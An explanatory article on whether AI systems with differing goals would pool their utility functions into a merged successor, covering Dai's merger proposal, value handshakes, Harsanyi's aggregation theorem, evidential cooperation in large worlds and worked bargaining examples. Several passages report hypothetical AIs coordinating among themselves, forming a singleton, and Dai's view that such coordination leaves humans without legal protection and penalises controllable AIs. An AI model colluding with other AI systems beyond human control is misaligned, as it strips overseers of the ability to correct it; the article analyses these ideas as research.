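# Coalitions among AI systems with different goals: when pooling utility functions stops being worthwhile

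## What does it mean for AI systems to pool their goals?

Pooling, or merger, is a proposed way for AI systems with different goals to cooperate. The systems stop competing and hand their resources to a single successor, which pursues a weighted combination of all their goals. The proposal dates from online discussions of superintelligent AI in the 2000s. The case for it rests partly on theorems that economists and philosophers have proved about combining several agents' preferences into one. The rest is conjecture about how very capable systems would behave, since no observed merger supports the argument.

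The usual example has two AIs, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as many staples as possible. Both need metal, and metal used for paperclips can't be used for staples. They can fight over the metal (conflict), divide it and work separately (partition), or build one system that makes both products on agreed terms (merger).

### Utility, bargains and coalitions

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When an agent does not know what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agents in this literature choose the action with the highest total. If the paperclip AI values every paperclip equally, a coin toss between nothing and 1,000 paperclips is worth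 as much to it as 500 paperclips for certain.

Utility numbers can be derived from a person's preferences between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives the example of someone who likes bananas most and coconuts least, so that a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, a strawberry has utility 0.7. The endpoint values are arbitrary, and setting them at 100 and 40 would describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

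Multiplying every number in the staple AI's utility function by a thousand wouldn't change its choices, but in a plain sum with the paperclip AI's function, staples would now far outweigh paperclips. A joint objective therefore needs weights, the numbers that multiply each party's function before the functions are added, and a weight has no meaning until the parties have fixed their scales.

A bargain also needs a fallback, called the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal. This might be a war, or an uneasy peace in which each AI works its own mines. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) defines a bargaining game by its players, the actions open to them, their utility functions and this fallback. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could improve it for one party without making another worse off. Many outcomes are usually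 Pareto optimal. Turning all the metal into paperclips is one, since making any staples would leave less metal for paperclips, but the staple AI would be unlikely to agree to it.

Adding a third AI that wants thumbtacks makes coalitions possible. A coalition is any group of parties that acts together, and the grand coalition contains all of them. Treutlein points out that in a pure bargaining game, if any party refuses a deal, all of them end up at the disagreement point. In reality, the paperclip and staple AIs could still make a deal without the thumbtack AI.

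### Dai's comparison with companies

The clearest early statement of the idea is *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), a message sent in July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. It begins with two ordinary companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of those costs but raises what economists call agency costs, which are the losses that arise because managers and staff have their own aims, plus the expense of monitoring them.

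Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice, but that the case for merging may be much stronger for them. In a merger, as he defined it, the two build a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Trade between AIs would still have its usual costs, but the merged AI would have no private aims to police. A company has to supervise its managers for as long as it exists, whereas the two original AIs would need to check their successor only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be easier than finding out what code an existing AI is really running.

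He concluded from this that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything, which would maximise a weighted average of all the original utility functions. He also described a variant without a successor, in which minds that can modify themselves could each adopt the same combined utility function. This requires somebody, such as a trusted third party, who can verify and enforce the change. The process might stop early, because once only two blocs remain there is no third party left to trust.

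The message is a few paragraphs of reasoning with no formal model. Its argument depends on the claim that the successor has no agency costs, which is true only if the builders can be sure what objective they have given it. Whether AI systems could be sure of that is a separate dispute. Parties that merge also still have to bargain over the weights, though they do so only once, while trading partners bargain over every deal.

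Dai made a broader claim years later in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong. He argued that AIs would probably be able to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging. AIs that can merge would, in his view, have little need for laws to keep peace among themselves, so humans should not count on those laws to protect them. He also argued that an AI that its owners can shut down or alter at will may be unable to merge with one that nobody can control, which would put the controllable AI at a disadvantage.

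### The value handshake

The idea is more popularly known as a "value handshake" (or "values handshake"). It comes from *The Hour I First Believed* (Alexander, 2018), a half-joking blog essay published on 1 April that ends by deriving something like God from the behaviour of superintelligences. The passage on handshakes still holds without the theology. In its example, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs encounter each other somewhere in between.

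Alexander listed reasons for the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI to avoid war. Either might lose and be destroyed. Both would build weapons with resources they could have used to make paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left so weak that a third party could destroy it, and the loser might wreck everything before it was defeated. Two superintelligences might also be able to predict the result, which would make fighting pointless. If both agree that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60%, they could rewrite themselves as one system that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

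Part of the reasoning about pooled goals is standard theory of war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to fighting, with terms close to each side's chance of winning. The essay adds that such compromises reflect power, regardless of what anyone considers fair. Perfect information is a strong condition, however, and rivals have reasons to hide what they know.

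Fearon's argument favours a settlement over a war, but not a merger over a division of the spoils, and writers on AI have not always distinguished between these two kinds of settlement. The LessWrong wiki entry *value handshakes* reproduces Alexander's passage, in which the handshake is the merger and a treaty giving each side half is the inferior alternative. *What is a "value handshake"?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, uses the term both for two AIs splitting the universe according to their strength and for the merger they might choose if their utility functions are compatible. Only the merger creates an agent with a joint objective, since a partition leaves two agents, each with its old goal and its own share of the resources.

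### How a merger would proceed

The paperclip and staple AIs would first negotiate the weights. Each knows roughly what it could expect from a war or a treaty, and will reject weights that leave it with less. At the same time, they have to fix the scales of their utility functions, for instance by agreeing that one paperclip counts as one unit for the first AI and one staple as one unit for the second. If they hold different beliefs about the world, they must also agree on which probabilities to use. Dai suggested in an aside that they combine their probabilities linearly, as they do their utilities, but later writers dispute this step.

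Next they build the successor in a place that both can monitor. Each AI checks that the design will pursue the agreed objective and that the other AI has not secretly added anything. The successor has no power yet, so if they find a fault at this stage, they only have to correct it.

The third step is to transfer the mines, factories, computers and data, ideally in small matched portions, to limit what either AI can gain by stopping halfway. If the paperclip AI handed over everything on the first day while the staple AI held back, the staple AI could turn on a partner with no means of defence.

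Finally, the original AIs shut down or rewrite themselves to share the successor's objective. An original that kept its old goal and some hidden resources would remain a threat to the new system. This step is awkward because whichever AI shuts down first has to trust the other to follow.

### Why the joint objective is a weighted sum

The successor could in principle maximise the product of the two utilities, or the lower of the two. But the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that it must maximise a weighted sum if two conditions hold. The first is that the parties and the successor all maximise expected utility. The second, a Pareto condition, is that if every party finds one prospect at least as good as another, the successor must too.

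Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof involving two people and fruit that carries over to the two AIs. Each AI's utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. The successor's utility runs from 0, when both AIs get their worst outcomes, to 1, when both get their best. Let $w$ be the successor's utility when the paperclip AI gets its best outcome and the staple AI its worst, and let $v$ be its utility in the reverse case. The task is to find $x$, the successor's utility for an outcome that the paperclip AI rates at $a$ and the staple AI at $s$.

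In one lottery, a fair coin decides whether both AIs get their part of this outcome or both get their worst. In another, the coin decides which AI gets its part while the other gets its worst. The paperclip AI has a half chance of $a$ and a half chance of 0 in both lotteries, so it is indifferent between them. The staple AI is also indifferent, so the successor must be too.

The first lottery is worth $x/2$ to the successor. For the second, suppose the paperclip AI alone gets its part. It sees that as equal to a chance $a$ of its very best outcome, and the staple AI is at its worst either way, so the successor must value the result at $aw$. By the same reasoning the other half of the lottery is worth $sv$. Setting the two lotteries equal gives

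$$x = aw + sv,$$

which is a weighted sum.

A successor that maximises the product of the utilities values the first of these lotteries at $as/2$ and the second at zero, although both AIs are indifferent between them. If the second lottery becomes very slightly better for both AIs, the successor still picks the first, which both now consider worse. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about designing an AI to serve all of humanity, argues that an AI built on any rule other than maximising a weighted sum of utilities can make a choice that everyone it serves would reject.

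The weights also have to stay the same from one question to the next. A reader of that post gave an example with two patients, Alice and Bob. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150, so both would put breast cancer first. Suppose Alice's values count double for breast cancer and Bob's count double for prostate cancer, because breast cancer mostly affects women and prostate cancer affects men. Breast cancer then scores 30 + 150 = 180 and prostate cancer scores 10 + 200 = 210, so the combined ranking puts prostate cancer first, the opposite of what both patients prefer.

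Harsanyi's result still holds approximately if the Pareto condition holds only approximately. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, relaxed the condition by a fixed margin and proved that the group's utility function then lies within half that margin of some weighted sum of the members' utility functions. The standard objection to the theorem, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report, is that even if its premises are true, the utility numbers may not measure anyone's well-being. This objection matters more for ethics than for a bargain between AIs. Other critics reject a premise, either the Pareto condition when outcomes are uncertain or the axioms of expected utility theory.

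### Why everyone needs the same weights

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single decision-maker. A related result covers parties that stay separate but each take the others' goals into account, as in Dai's variant with self-modifying minds. Oesterheld, writing about cooperation between civilisations too far apart to communicate, argued that they get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utility functions. Treutlein proved a version of this, showing that the outcome is Pareto optimal if all parties maximise the same sum with positive weights, but not if any two use different weights.

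For example, suppose each AI runs one factory, and each factory can make any mix of $c$ paperclips and $s$ staples (in thousands) for which $c^2 + s^2 = 100^2$. A factory that makes only paperclips can produce 100,000. It can add its first few staples by giving up almost no paperclips, but each further staple means giving up more paperclips than the last.

If each AI pursues only its own goal, they make a total of 100 paperclips and 100 staples. If each instead gives its own product three times the weight of the other's, the paperclip AI's factory makes about 95 paperclips and 32 staples, the staple AI's factory does the reverse, and the totals rise to about 126 of each. The first factory could then give up one paperclip to make roughly three more staples, while the second could give up one staple to make roughly three more paperclips. Together, these changes would add about two of each product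 to the totals. Such gains remain possible until both factories can trade paperclips for staples at the same rate, which happens when both AIs use the same weights. With equal weights, each factory makes about 71 of each product, and the totals reach about 141.

The theorem does not determine which common weights to choose. If both factories counted a paperclip as worth two staples, they would produce about 179 paperclips and 89 staples. This outcome is also Pareto optimal, but the staple AI could have had 100 staples by refusing to cooperate.

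Treutlein's proof makes two assumptions that hold for the factories but may not hold in other cases. First, each party's contribution must simply add to the others', which fails if an AI cares about, say, an average across all factories. Second, the trade-off curves must be smooth. Where a curve has a corner, parties with slightly different weights can settle on the same point and lose nothing.

### Conflict, partition and merger compared

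Alexander gave two reasons for preferring a merger to a treaty. A merged system can put each resource to its best use without trading, and it can present a united front to a third party. To illustrate the first reason, suppose there are 100 tonnes of soft wire and 100 tonnes of hard wire. A tonne of soft wire makes three crates of paperclips or one of staples, and a tonne of hard wire makes one crate of paperclips or three of staples. The paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, which would destroy a quarter of the wire.

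| Arrangement | Paperclips (crates) | Staples (crates) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict (expected) | 180 | 120 |
| Partition: 60% and 40% of each kind of wire | 240 | 160 |
| Merger with weights of 60 and 40 | 300 | 300 |
| Partition, then a free swap of wire, tonne for tonne | 320 | 240 |

Partition beats war for both sides, as Fearon would predict. The merger beats the plain partition for both, because the successor sends all the soft wire to paperclips and all the hard wire to staples. (It would do the same at any weights between 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. This is one of the corners just mentioned, and it also shows that a weight of 60% is not a 60% share of the output.)

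In the last row, the paperclip AI can trade 40 tonnes of its hard wire for 40 tonnes of the staple AI's soft wire after the partition. It ends up with 320 crates, more than the merger offers, so it has no reason to pool on those terms.

Trading usually uses up some output, which was Dai's point about companies. If haggling, inspection and broken promises consume a tenth of what each side makes, the swap yields 288 crates of paperclips and 216 of staples, and both AIs do better by merging. The paperclip AI breaks even when trading consumes one-sixteenth of output. Merging also takes resources, for negotiating and for checking the successor. Even when trade loses a tenth, the paperclip AI gains only 12 crates by merging, so it would do better to stay separate and trade if merging used up more than 4% of its 300 crates. The staple AI would gain 84 crates, so it would have a much stronger reason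 to merge.

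## How far apart can goals be before pooling stops paying?

In the wire example, the merger beat a plain partition because soft wire suited paperclips and hard wire suited staples. If both kinds had worked equally well for both products, the successor could have done no better than the two AIs working separately, and the effort of building it would have been wasted. Pooling is worthwhile only when combined resources can do something for both parties that divided resources can't, and that gain outweighs the effort of merging.

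### A product that both AIs value

In an example constructed for this reference, two AIs each hold half a unit of resources. Each can spend its resources on its own product, which is worth 1 per unit to itself and nothing to the other AI. It can also spend them on a joint product, which is worth $h$ per unit to each AI. For the paperclip and staple AIs, the joint product might be a fastener that counts partly as a paperclip and partly as a staple.

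If they partition the resources, each AI makes its own product and gets 0.5. As long as $h$ is below 1, neither has a reason to make the joint product alone, because it gets more from its own. A successor that spends the whole unit on the joint product gives each AI $h$. If merging costs each of them $k$, pooling pays when

$$h > 0.5 + k.$$

With $h = 0.8$, each AI gets 0.8 instead of 0.5, so merging is worthwhile if the overhead $k$ is less than 0.3 for each of them. With $h = 0.55$ and $k = 0.1$, each ends up with 0.45 and would have done better alone, even though the joint product uses the resources more efficiently. Verifying the successor may account for most of $k$, so overlapping goals are of little use to AIs that can't easily check each other's work.

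If $h$ is below 0.5, the successor has no use for the joint product. Suppose $h = 0.4$ and the two goals have equal weights. A unit spent on the joint product adds 0.8 to the joint objective, while a unit spent on paperclips or staples adds 1. The successor can do no better for both AIs than to split the resources between paperclips and staples, as they would have done without it. Each AI is left with $0.5 - k$.

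Goals can also be too similar for a merger to be useful. If $h$ is above 1, each AI prefers the joint product to its own and will make it without an agreement. A merger is useful only when $h$ lies between $0.5 + k$ and 1, where each AI wants the joint product made but would rather the other made it. With $h = 0.8$, an AI that switches to its own product while the other keeps making the joint one gets 0.9, and the other gets 0.4. If both switch, each gets 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A treaty that reliably bound both AIs to make the joint product would solve the problem as well as a merger would, so $k$ also has to be compared with the utility lost to enforcing a treaty.

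Unequal holdings affect how a merged successor must divide its resources more than they affect how high $h$ must be for both AIs to benefit. Suppose the paperclip AI holds 0.7 of the resources and $h = 0.6$. It would refuse to put everything into the joint product, because it would get 0.6 instead of the 0.7 it gets under partition. But if the successor put 0.6 of the resources into the joint product and 0.4 into paperclips, the paperclip AI would get 0.76 and the staple AI 0.36, both more than under partition. Ignoring losses from the merger itself, some mix of this kind benefits both AIs whenever $h$ is above 0.5.

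It is unclear how often real goals overlap this much, but very different goals can require the same means. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, notes that people who want to change society in opposite directions will all try to acquire money and political influence. For two AIs, the best candidate for a shared means is probably knowledge. A better way of smelting metal helps make both paperclips and staples, and one AI can use it without leaving less for the other. But the AIs could share the method without pooling their utility functions.

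### Comparative advantage and economies of scale

Two parties can gain from cooperating even if there is no product they both want, as long as one holds something the other can put to better use. In Oesterheld's cake example, every player's utility rises in proportion to the amount eaten, so the gains don't depend on anyone getting full.

Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla but has three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. If each cake of a player's less-preferred flavour counts as 1 (and either flavour counts as 1 for player 3), they start with utilities of 3, 3 and 1. Redistributing the same six cakes so that player 1 has one strawberry and two vanilla, player 2 has one strawberry, and player 3 has two vanilla raises their utilities to 5, 4 and 2.

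These gains disappear when each party is already best at serving its own goal. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples, and suggests that motivation and experience may have made each better at producing what they want. The queen may also not know exactly what the king wants, which would make her worse at providing it. This situation could be common, since an AI built by people who cared about paperclips would presumably come with paperclip machinery.

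Economies of scale can make pooling more or less worthwhile. In one version of Oesterheld's story, each monarch has a hundred tons of steel and becomes more efficient at making a product the more of it they make, so it is wasteful for either to split production between two products. Total output is largest when the queen makes only paperclips and the king makes only staples. They would do this without any compromise, so they gain nothing from one.

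That holds if each monarch can use only their own steel, but the conclusion reverses if they can move it. Suppose output is the square of the tonnage, so that 100 tons make 10,000 paperclips or staples and 200 tons make 40,000. The monarchs could put all the steel in one place and toss a coin for which product to make. Each would expect 20,000 of their own product, twice what they get alone. But the loser would get nothing and would want to back out after the toss, so the agreement has to bind them beforehand.

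Sharing a fixed cost brings a smaller gain. If two AIs with 50 units each both build a smelter that takes 10 units, each has 40 left. If they share one smelter, each has 45 left. Pooling would be worthwhile if each AI lost less than 5 units by it, but so would an agreement to share the smelter.

### Diminishing returns

Treutlein gives an example in which Alice has 10 units of a resource, Bob has 5, and each can spend on either person's goals. Alice's utility is the number of units spent on her. Bob's utility gets harder to produce as it accumulates. For either of them, producing $x$ units of utility for Bob costs $x^2/2$ units of the resource, so the first units of utility are very cheap. If Alice spends $A$ on herself and Bob spends $B$ on Alice, their utilities are

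$$u_{\text{Alice}} = A + B, \qquad u_{\text{Bob}} = \sqrt{2(10 - A)} + \sqrt{2(5 - B)}.$$

If both spend everything on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Treutlein's compromise is the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. Alice then spends about 1.85 units on Bob, and Bob spends about 3.15 on Alice. Her utility rises to about 11.3 and his to about 3.85.

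Bob can give away most of his resources and still gain because his last few units added very little to his utility. Diverting 3.15 of his 5 units lowers his utility by about 1.24. The 1.85 units that Alice spends on him raise it by about 1.92, because the first units of utility she provides take the fewest resources.

The gain depends on Bob's utility having two square roots, one for what Alice does and one for what he does, so that diminishing returns apply to each separately. If Bob cared only about the total spent on him, his utility would be $\sqrt{2(15 - A - B)}$. Every unit he gained would then be a unit lost to Alice, and no deal could leave both better off than if each spent everything on themselves. Treutlein's model deliberately excludes values that depend only on the total.

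Diminishing returns on a shared stock of metal give two AIs a reason to avoid war, but no reason to prefer a merger to a partition. If an AI's utility is the square root of its share, half the metal for certain gives it a utility of 0.71, while a war with an even chance of winning everything or nothing gives it an expected utility of only 0.5.

Even when returns diminish separately for each goal, the gains from pooling can be tiny. The factories had plenty to trade because their trade-off curves bent gradually. Treutlein notes that if the curve bends sharply near the point where each party pursues only its own goal, the best compromise is very close to that point, so the parties have hardly anything to trade.

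### Goals with nothing in common

Suppose instead that the paperclip and staple AIs have linear utilities, that all metal is alike, and that a tonne makes as many paperclips as staples wherever it is used. The two AIs value no product in common. If each holds half the metal, partition gives each a utility of 0.5, and any other use of the metal gives at least one of them less. Merging therefore has no benefit over partition, and it uses up resources.

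*Paretotopian goal alignment* (Drexler, 2024), an essay about people, companies and states rather than merging AIs, calls the division of fixed resources a zero-sum game. It adds that the parties' interests remain directly opposed even if each extra unit is worth less to a party the more it has, which is also the point about Bob's total.

The two AIs in this case are rivals only because metal is scarce. With unlimited metal, both could have all they wanted. Goals that are opposed in themselves are harder to reconcile. Imagine one AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants as few as possible. If $x$ is the number of paperclips and the weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the joint objective is

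$$w_1 x - w_2 x = (w_1 - w_2)\,x.$$

If the two goals have equal weight, the terms cancel and the successor is indifferent to how many paperclips exist. When one goal has more weight, the successor pursues it as single-mindedly as the AI that held it would have, so the other AI does no better than if it had surrendered.

Two AIs with opposite goals can still gain from a deal if fighting would make them lose something they both care about. Suppose one wants as many paperclips as possible, the other wants as few as possible, and they would fight over a factory that can make 100. The paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60% and run the factory at full capacity, while its opponent would shut the factory down if it won. Each paperclip adds 1 to the paperclip AI's utility and subtracts 1 from its opponent's, and a war would subtract 10 from both. The paperclip AI can then expect $60 - 10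 = 50$ from a war, and its opponent $-60 - 10 = -70$. Any agreement to make between 50 and 70 paperclips is better for both, and at 60 each gains 10.

A joint objective is still a poor way to write down that agreement. With equal weights, only the cost of fighting remains in the objective, so the successor would avoid a war but have no preference between making 50 paperclips and making 70. The parties would have to agree on the number separately, which would already amount to a treaty.

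If both AIs care about losses from fighting only because those losses change the number of paperclips, even this gain disappears. Any change the war makes to that number is exactly as good for one AI as it is bad for the other, so every outcome, including war, is Pareto optimal.

### Cooperation without contact

The parties so far could meet and make a deal. In the same 2017 paper, Oesterheld argued that agents too far apart to communicate might still cooperate if they reason in similar ways. The idea builds on a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without consulting one another. Cooperating gives everyone else \$2, while defecting gives the defector \$5. If all twenty cooperate, each gets \$38, and if all defect, each gets \$5. But whatever the others do, each player gets \$5 more by defecting.

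According to the letter, Hofstadter chose the players because they think alike. Each player's decision to cooperate or defect is then evidence that the others are making the same decision. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason superrationality.

Oesterheld thinks it rarely matters in ordinary life, because people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices. But if the universe is vast, it probably contains many civilisations that we can't observe and that reason somewhat as we do. We and some of these civilisations may care about what happens in each other's part of the universe. Someone who wants only to reduce suffering, and lives where little is left, might have to choose between reducing it by one more unit and producing 100 units of value for distant agents who care about art or science. Elsewhere, an art lover who already has plenty of art may face the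 reverse choice. If the two think alike, each has a reason to help the other's cause.

Oesterheld put this into a simple calculation. Suppose $n$ agents always make the same choice. Each can produce $b_{\text{own}}$ units of utility for itself, or $b_{\text{other}}$ units for each of $m$ agents picked at random. If everyone helps others, any one agent has a chance of $m/n$ of being among the beneficiaries of each of the $n$ choices, so it expects $n \times (m/n) \times b_{\text{other}} = m\,b_{\text{other}}$. Helping others is therefore better when

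$$m\,b_{\text{other}} > b_{\text{own}}.$$

The number of agents cancels out. Any special concern for one's own goals also cancels out, because the rule is to choose whichever option produces more total utility. Oesterheld acknowledged that the assumptions are unrealistic. They include identical choices, perfect correlation and goals that neither help nor hinder one another.

The proposal is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and its foundations are disputed. Under causal decision theory, as usually understood, an agent counts only what its action causes, and we cannot affect a civilisation beyond our reach. Under evidential decision theory, the agent also counts what its action is evidence for. Even someone who accepts the evidential view might doubt that our choices are much evidence of what distant aliens will choose. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor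 did some of the work on ECL, but according to CLR's *Overview* of the field, ECL is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

ECL is useful here because its agents have no successor to build or check and can't fight, which removes two of the factors discussed above. Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on what the agents could do for each other and on what each believes about who else exists.

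### What each side believes about the other

Treutlein modelled this with a large number of civilisations, each belonging to a type that specifies its values and circumstances. Let $p(t' \mid t)$ be the probability that a civilisation of type $t$ assigns to any other civilisation being of type $t'$. Let $u_{t',t}$ be the utility that a civilisation of type $t'$ produces for one of type $t$. Everyone can follow a default plan $\alpha$, such as pursuing their own values, or a compromise $\beta$. If there are many civilisations, what any one of them does for itself is a negligible part of its total, and the compromise is worthwhile for type $t$ when

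$$\sum_{t' \neq t} p(t' \mid t)\,\bigl[u_{t',t}(\beta) - u_{t',t}(\alpha)\bigr] \;\geq\; p(t \mid t)\,\bigl[u_{t,t}(\alpha) - u_{t,t}(\beta)\bigr].$$

The left side is what type $t$ expects to gain because other types start helping it, and the right side is what it expects to lose because civilisations like itself spend less on the values they share. (The inequality printed in Treutlein's paper swaps $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the left. The version here follows the paper's explanation of it.)

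For example, suppose a compromise would lead every paperclip civilisation to make 10 fewer paperclips and every staple civilisation to make 40 more. If a paperclip civilisation thinks that half the others want staples, it expects to gain 20 paperclips and lose 5 per other civilisation. If it thinks that only a tenth of them want staples, it expects to gain 4 and lose 9, so it should refuse. It breaks even if it thinks that a fifth of them want staples. If it is certain that everyone else wants paperclips, it has nobody to trade with.

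A rare type can still take part in a compromise, provided everyone agrees on how rare it is. In one of Treutlein's examples, both types believe that three-quarters of civilisations belong to the first type and a quarter to the second. Without a compromise, their expected utilities are 0.75 and 0.25. A Nash bargain weighted by how common the types are raises these to about 0.92 and 0.39.

The gains from pooling shrink when each type thinks its own kind is more common than the other type thinks it is. Each then expects to make sacrifices often and to get help from the other rarely. This case seems more likely, because a civilisation's own existence is some evidence that others resemble it. Treutlein assumes that all types start from the same probabilities and differ only because each has learned its own type. Dropping that assumption could reduce the gains further or make the analysis fail.

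### The double decrease

The shape of the utility functions affects how quickly the gains shrink. In some cases, halving the belief in the other side cuts the gains to about a quarter. Treutlein credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who called it a "double decrease".

Suppose two agents who reason alike can each give the other $x$ units of utility at a loss of $x^2/2$ to themselves, the same rule as in Bob's example. If both are sure that the other exists, they do best by each giving 1 unit. Each then loses half a unit and receives 1, for a net gain of half a unit.

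Now suppose each thinks there is only a probability $q$ that the other exists. Giving $x$ brings an expected return of $qx$ and costs $x^2/2$, so the best amount to give is $q$, and the expected gain is

$$q \times q - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{q^2}{2}.$$

When $q$ is 1/2, the gain falls to 1/8, a quarter of what it was. The other agent's help is half as likely to arrive, and there is half as much of it because that agent has the same doubts and also cuts back.

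Treutlein found the same pattern in a model with two types whose utilities are the square roots of the resources spent on them. Let $b$ be the probability that each type assigns to any other civilisation being of the other type. At the Nash bargaining solution, each type's utility exceeds what it could get without cooperating by a fraction

$$\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{b}{1 - b}\right)^2} - 1,$$

which is close to $b^2/2$ when $b$ is small. The share of its resources that a civilisation spends on the other type shrinks at a similar rate, from a half when $b$ is 50% to about 1% when $b$ is 10%.

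With logarithmic utilities, the gains fall more slowly. The table below shows the gains Treutlein's formulas give for three values of $b$. The columns measure utility on different scales, so only their rates of decline are comparable.

| Belief in the other type | Square-root utility | Logarithmic, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
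| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

Lowering the belief from 50% to 10% cuts the gain by a factor of nearly 70 under square-root utility, and by a factor of 10 under logarithmic utility with a billion units.

The difference comes from how much a smaller gift is worth. With logarithmic utility, the best share to spend on the other type is $b$. At 50% that is 500 million of the billion units, and at 10% it is 100 million. The logarithms of these amounts are about 20.0 and 18.4, so a gift one-fifth the size is worth over nine-tenths as much to whoever receives it. The benefit of cooperating therefore falls mainly because the gift is less likely to be received, and hardly at all because it is smaller. Cooperation stops only when $b$ falls below one divided by the number of units, which is 1% in the column with 100 units.

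### Paretotopia

Treutlein calls the logarithmic case "Paretotopia", after an argument that Drexler made in a 2018 talk and returned to in the 2024 essay. Drexler considers what would happen if technology suddenly multiplied the available resources a thousandfold. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling is worth the same, so going from \$100,000 to \$200,000 is worth as much as going from \$100 million to \$200 million. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that getting a substantial share of such an expansion would then matter much more than getting the largest share, and that grabbing too much would risk a conflict in which everyone could lose.

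Suppose two parties start with half a unit each. If the total grows to 1,000 units and they share it equally, each has 1,000 times what it started with, a gain of 6.9 on a natural logarithmic scale. A party that took 90% would gain 7.5. If trying for the larger share carried more than about an 8% risk of a conflict that wiped out the whole gain, the equal split would be better. With growth of only 50%, an equal split gains 0.4 and a 90% share gains 1.0, so trying for the larger share remains attractive, as Drexler also notes.

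The essay acknowledges that logarithmic utility describes people only roughly. Most would care far more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a fortune they had just been promised. The essay also accepts that some people want status or power over others, and making everyone richer doesn't create more of either in the same way.

The assumption of diminishing returns is the weak point for AI systems. An AI that values every paperclip equally would see 900 units as 80% better than 500, however much the total had grown. To get the larger share, it would accept up to about a 44% risk of losing the whole gain.

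## Can one combined utility function serve every member?

Two AIs can have a lot to gain from cooperating even when no weighted sum of their utility functions gives a deal both would accept. Dai (2008) gave an example in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, two months after proposing that AIs merge.

The example again has a paperclip AI and a staple AI, but this time each cares only about reaching a target. An AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. They can't both reach 60%, and splitting the universe in half is useless to them because both would get 0, as they would after a ruinous war.

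Suppose two AIs with different targets build a successor that maximises the unweighted sum of their utilities. Reaching either target gives the successor a utility of 1, so it puts all its resources into whichever one it is more likely to reach, even if the difference is tiny. If the AIs know beforehand which target that is, the AI with the other target will refuse to merge.

In an example made up for this reference, a successor that put everything into paperclips would have a 0.95 chance of reaching the paperclip target, and one that put everything into staples would have a 0.94 chance of reaching the staple target. If the AIs went to war instead, each would have a 0.40 chance of reaching its own target, leaving a 0.20 chance that both fail.

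| Arrangement | Paperclip AI's chance | Staple AI's chance |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Partition, half each | 0 | 0 |
| Merger, plain sum | 0.95 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss, then a successor with the winner's goal | 0.475 | 0.47 |

Both AIs prefer the coin toss to a war, but the staple AI prefers a war to the plain sum, even though the sum gives its goal the same weight as its rival's. A positive weight therefore doesn't guarantee a member any resources. It only sets the rate at which the successor trades one goal against the other, and if paperclips add more to the weighted sum than staples made with the same resources, the successor never makes a staple.

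Adjusting the weights doesn't help much. If the staple AI's weight is 2% higher than the paperclip AI's, the successor makes only staples. If the ratio is exactly 95 to 94, the successor is indifferent between staples, paperclips and a coin toss between them, but any new evidence about the odds would break the tie. It would never strictly prefer the coin toss, because an expected-utility maximiser values a fifty-fifty gamble at the average of its two prizes, which is never more than the better prize.

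Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standard theory might refuse to merge into a third rational AI, yet agree to merge into an irrational one. He suspected that the theory, developed for individuals, is inadequate for agents that represent groups.

The difficulty depends on the AIs knowing the odds when they sign. Suppose instead that one target will turn out to be reachable with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.85, and that neither AI has any idea which target is which. Under the plain sum, each has a 50% chance that the successor will choose its goal, so its expected utility is 0.475. A coin toss would give each only 0.45, because it would sometimes pick the harder target.

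### Drawing the weights by lot

One reader of Dai's example proposed that both AIs give up their power, hold a coin toss that both trust, and only then build a successor that maximises the winner's utility function. In a more general version by cousin it, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, the parties bargain over a probability distribution on weights, draw from it once, and build a successor with the weights drawn. The successor is then an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and all the randomness is in how the parties chose it.

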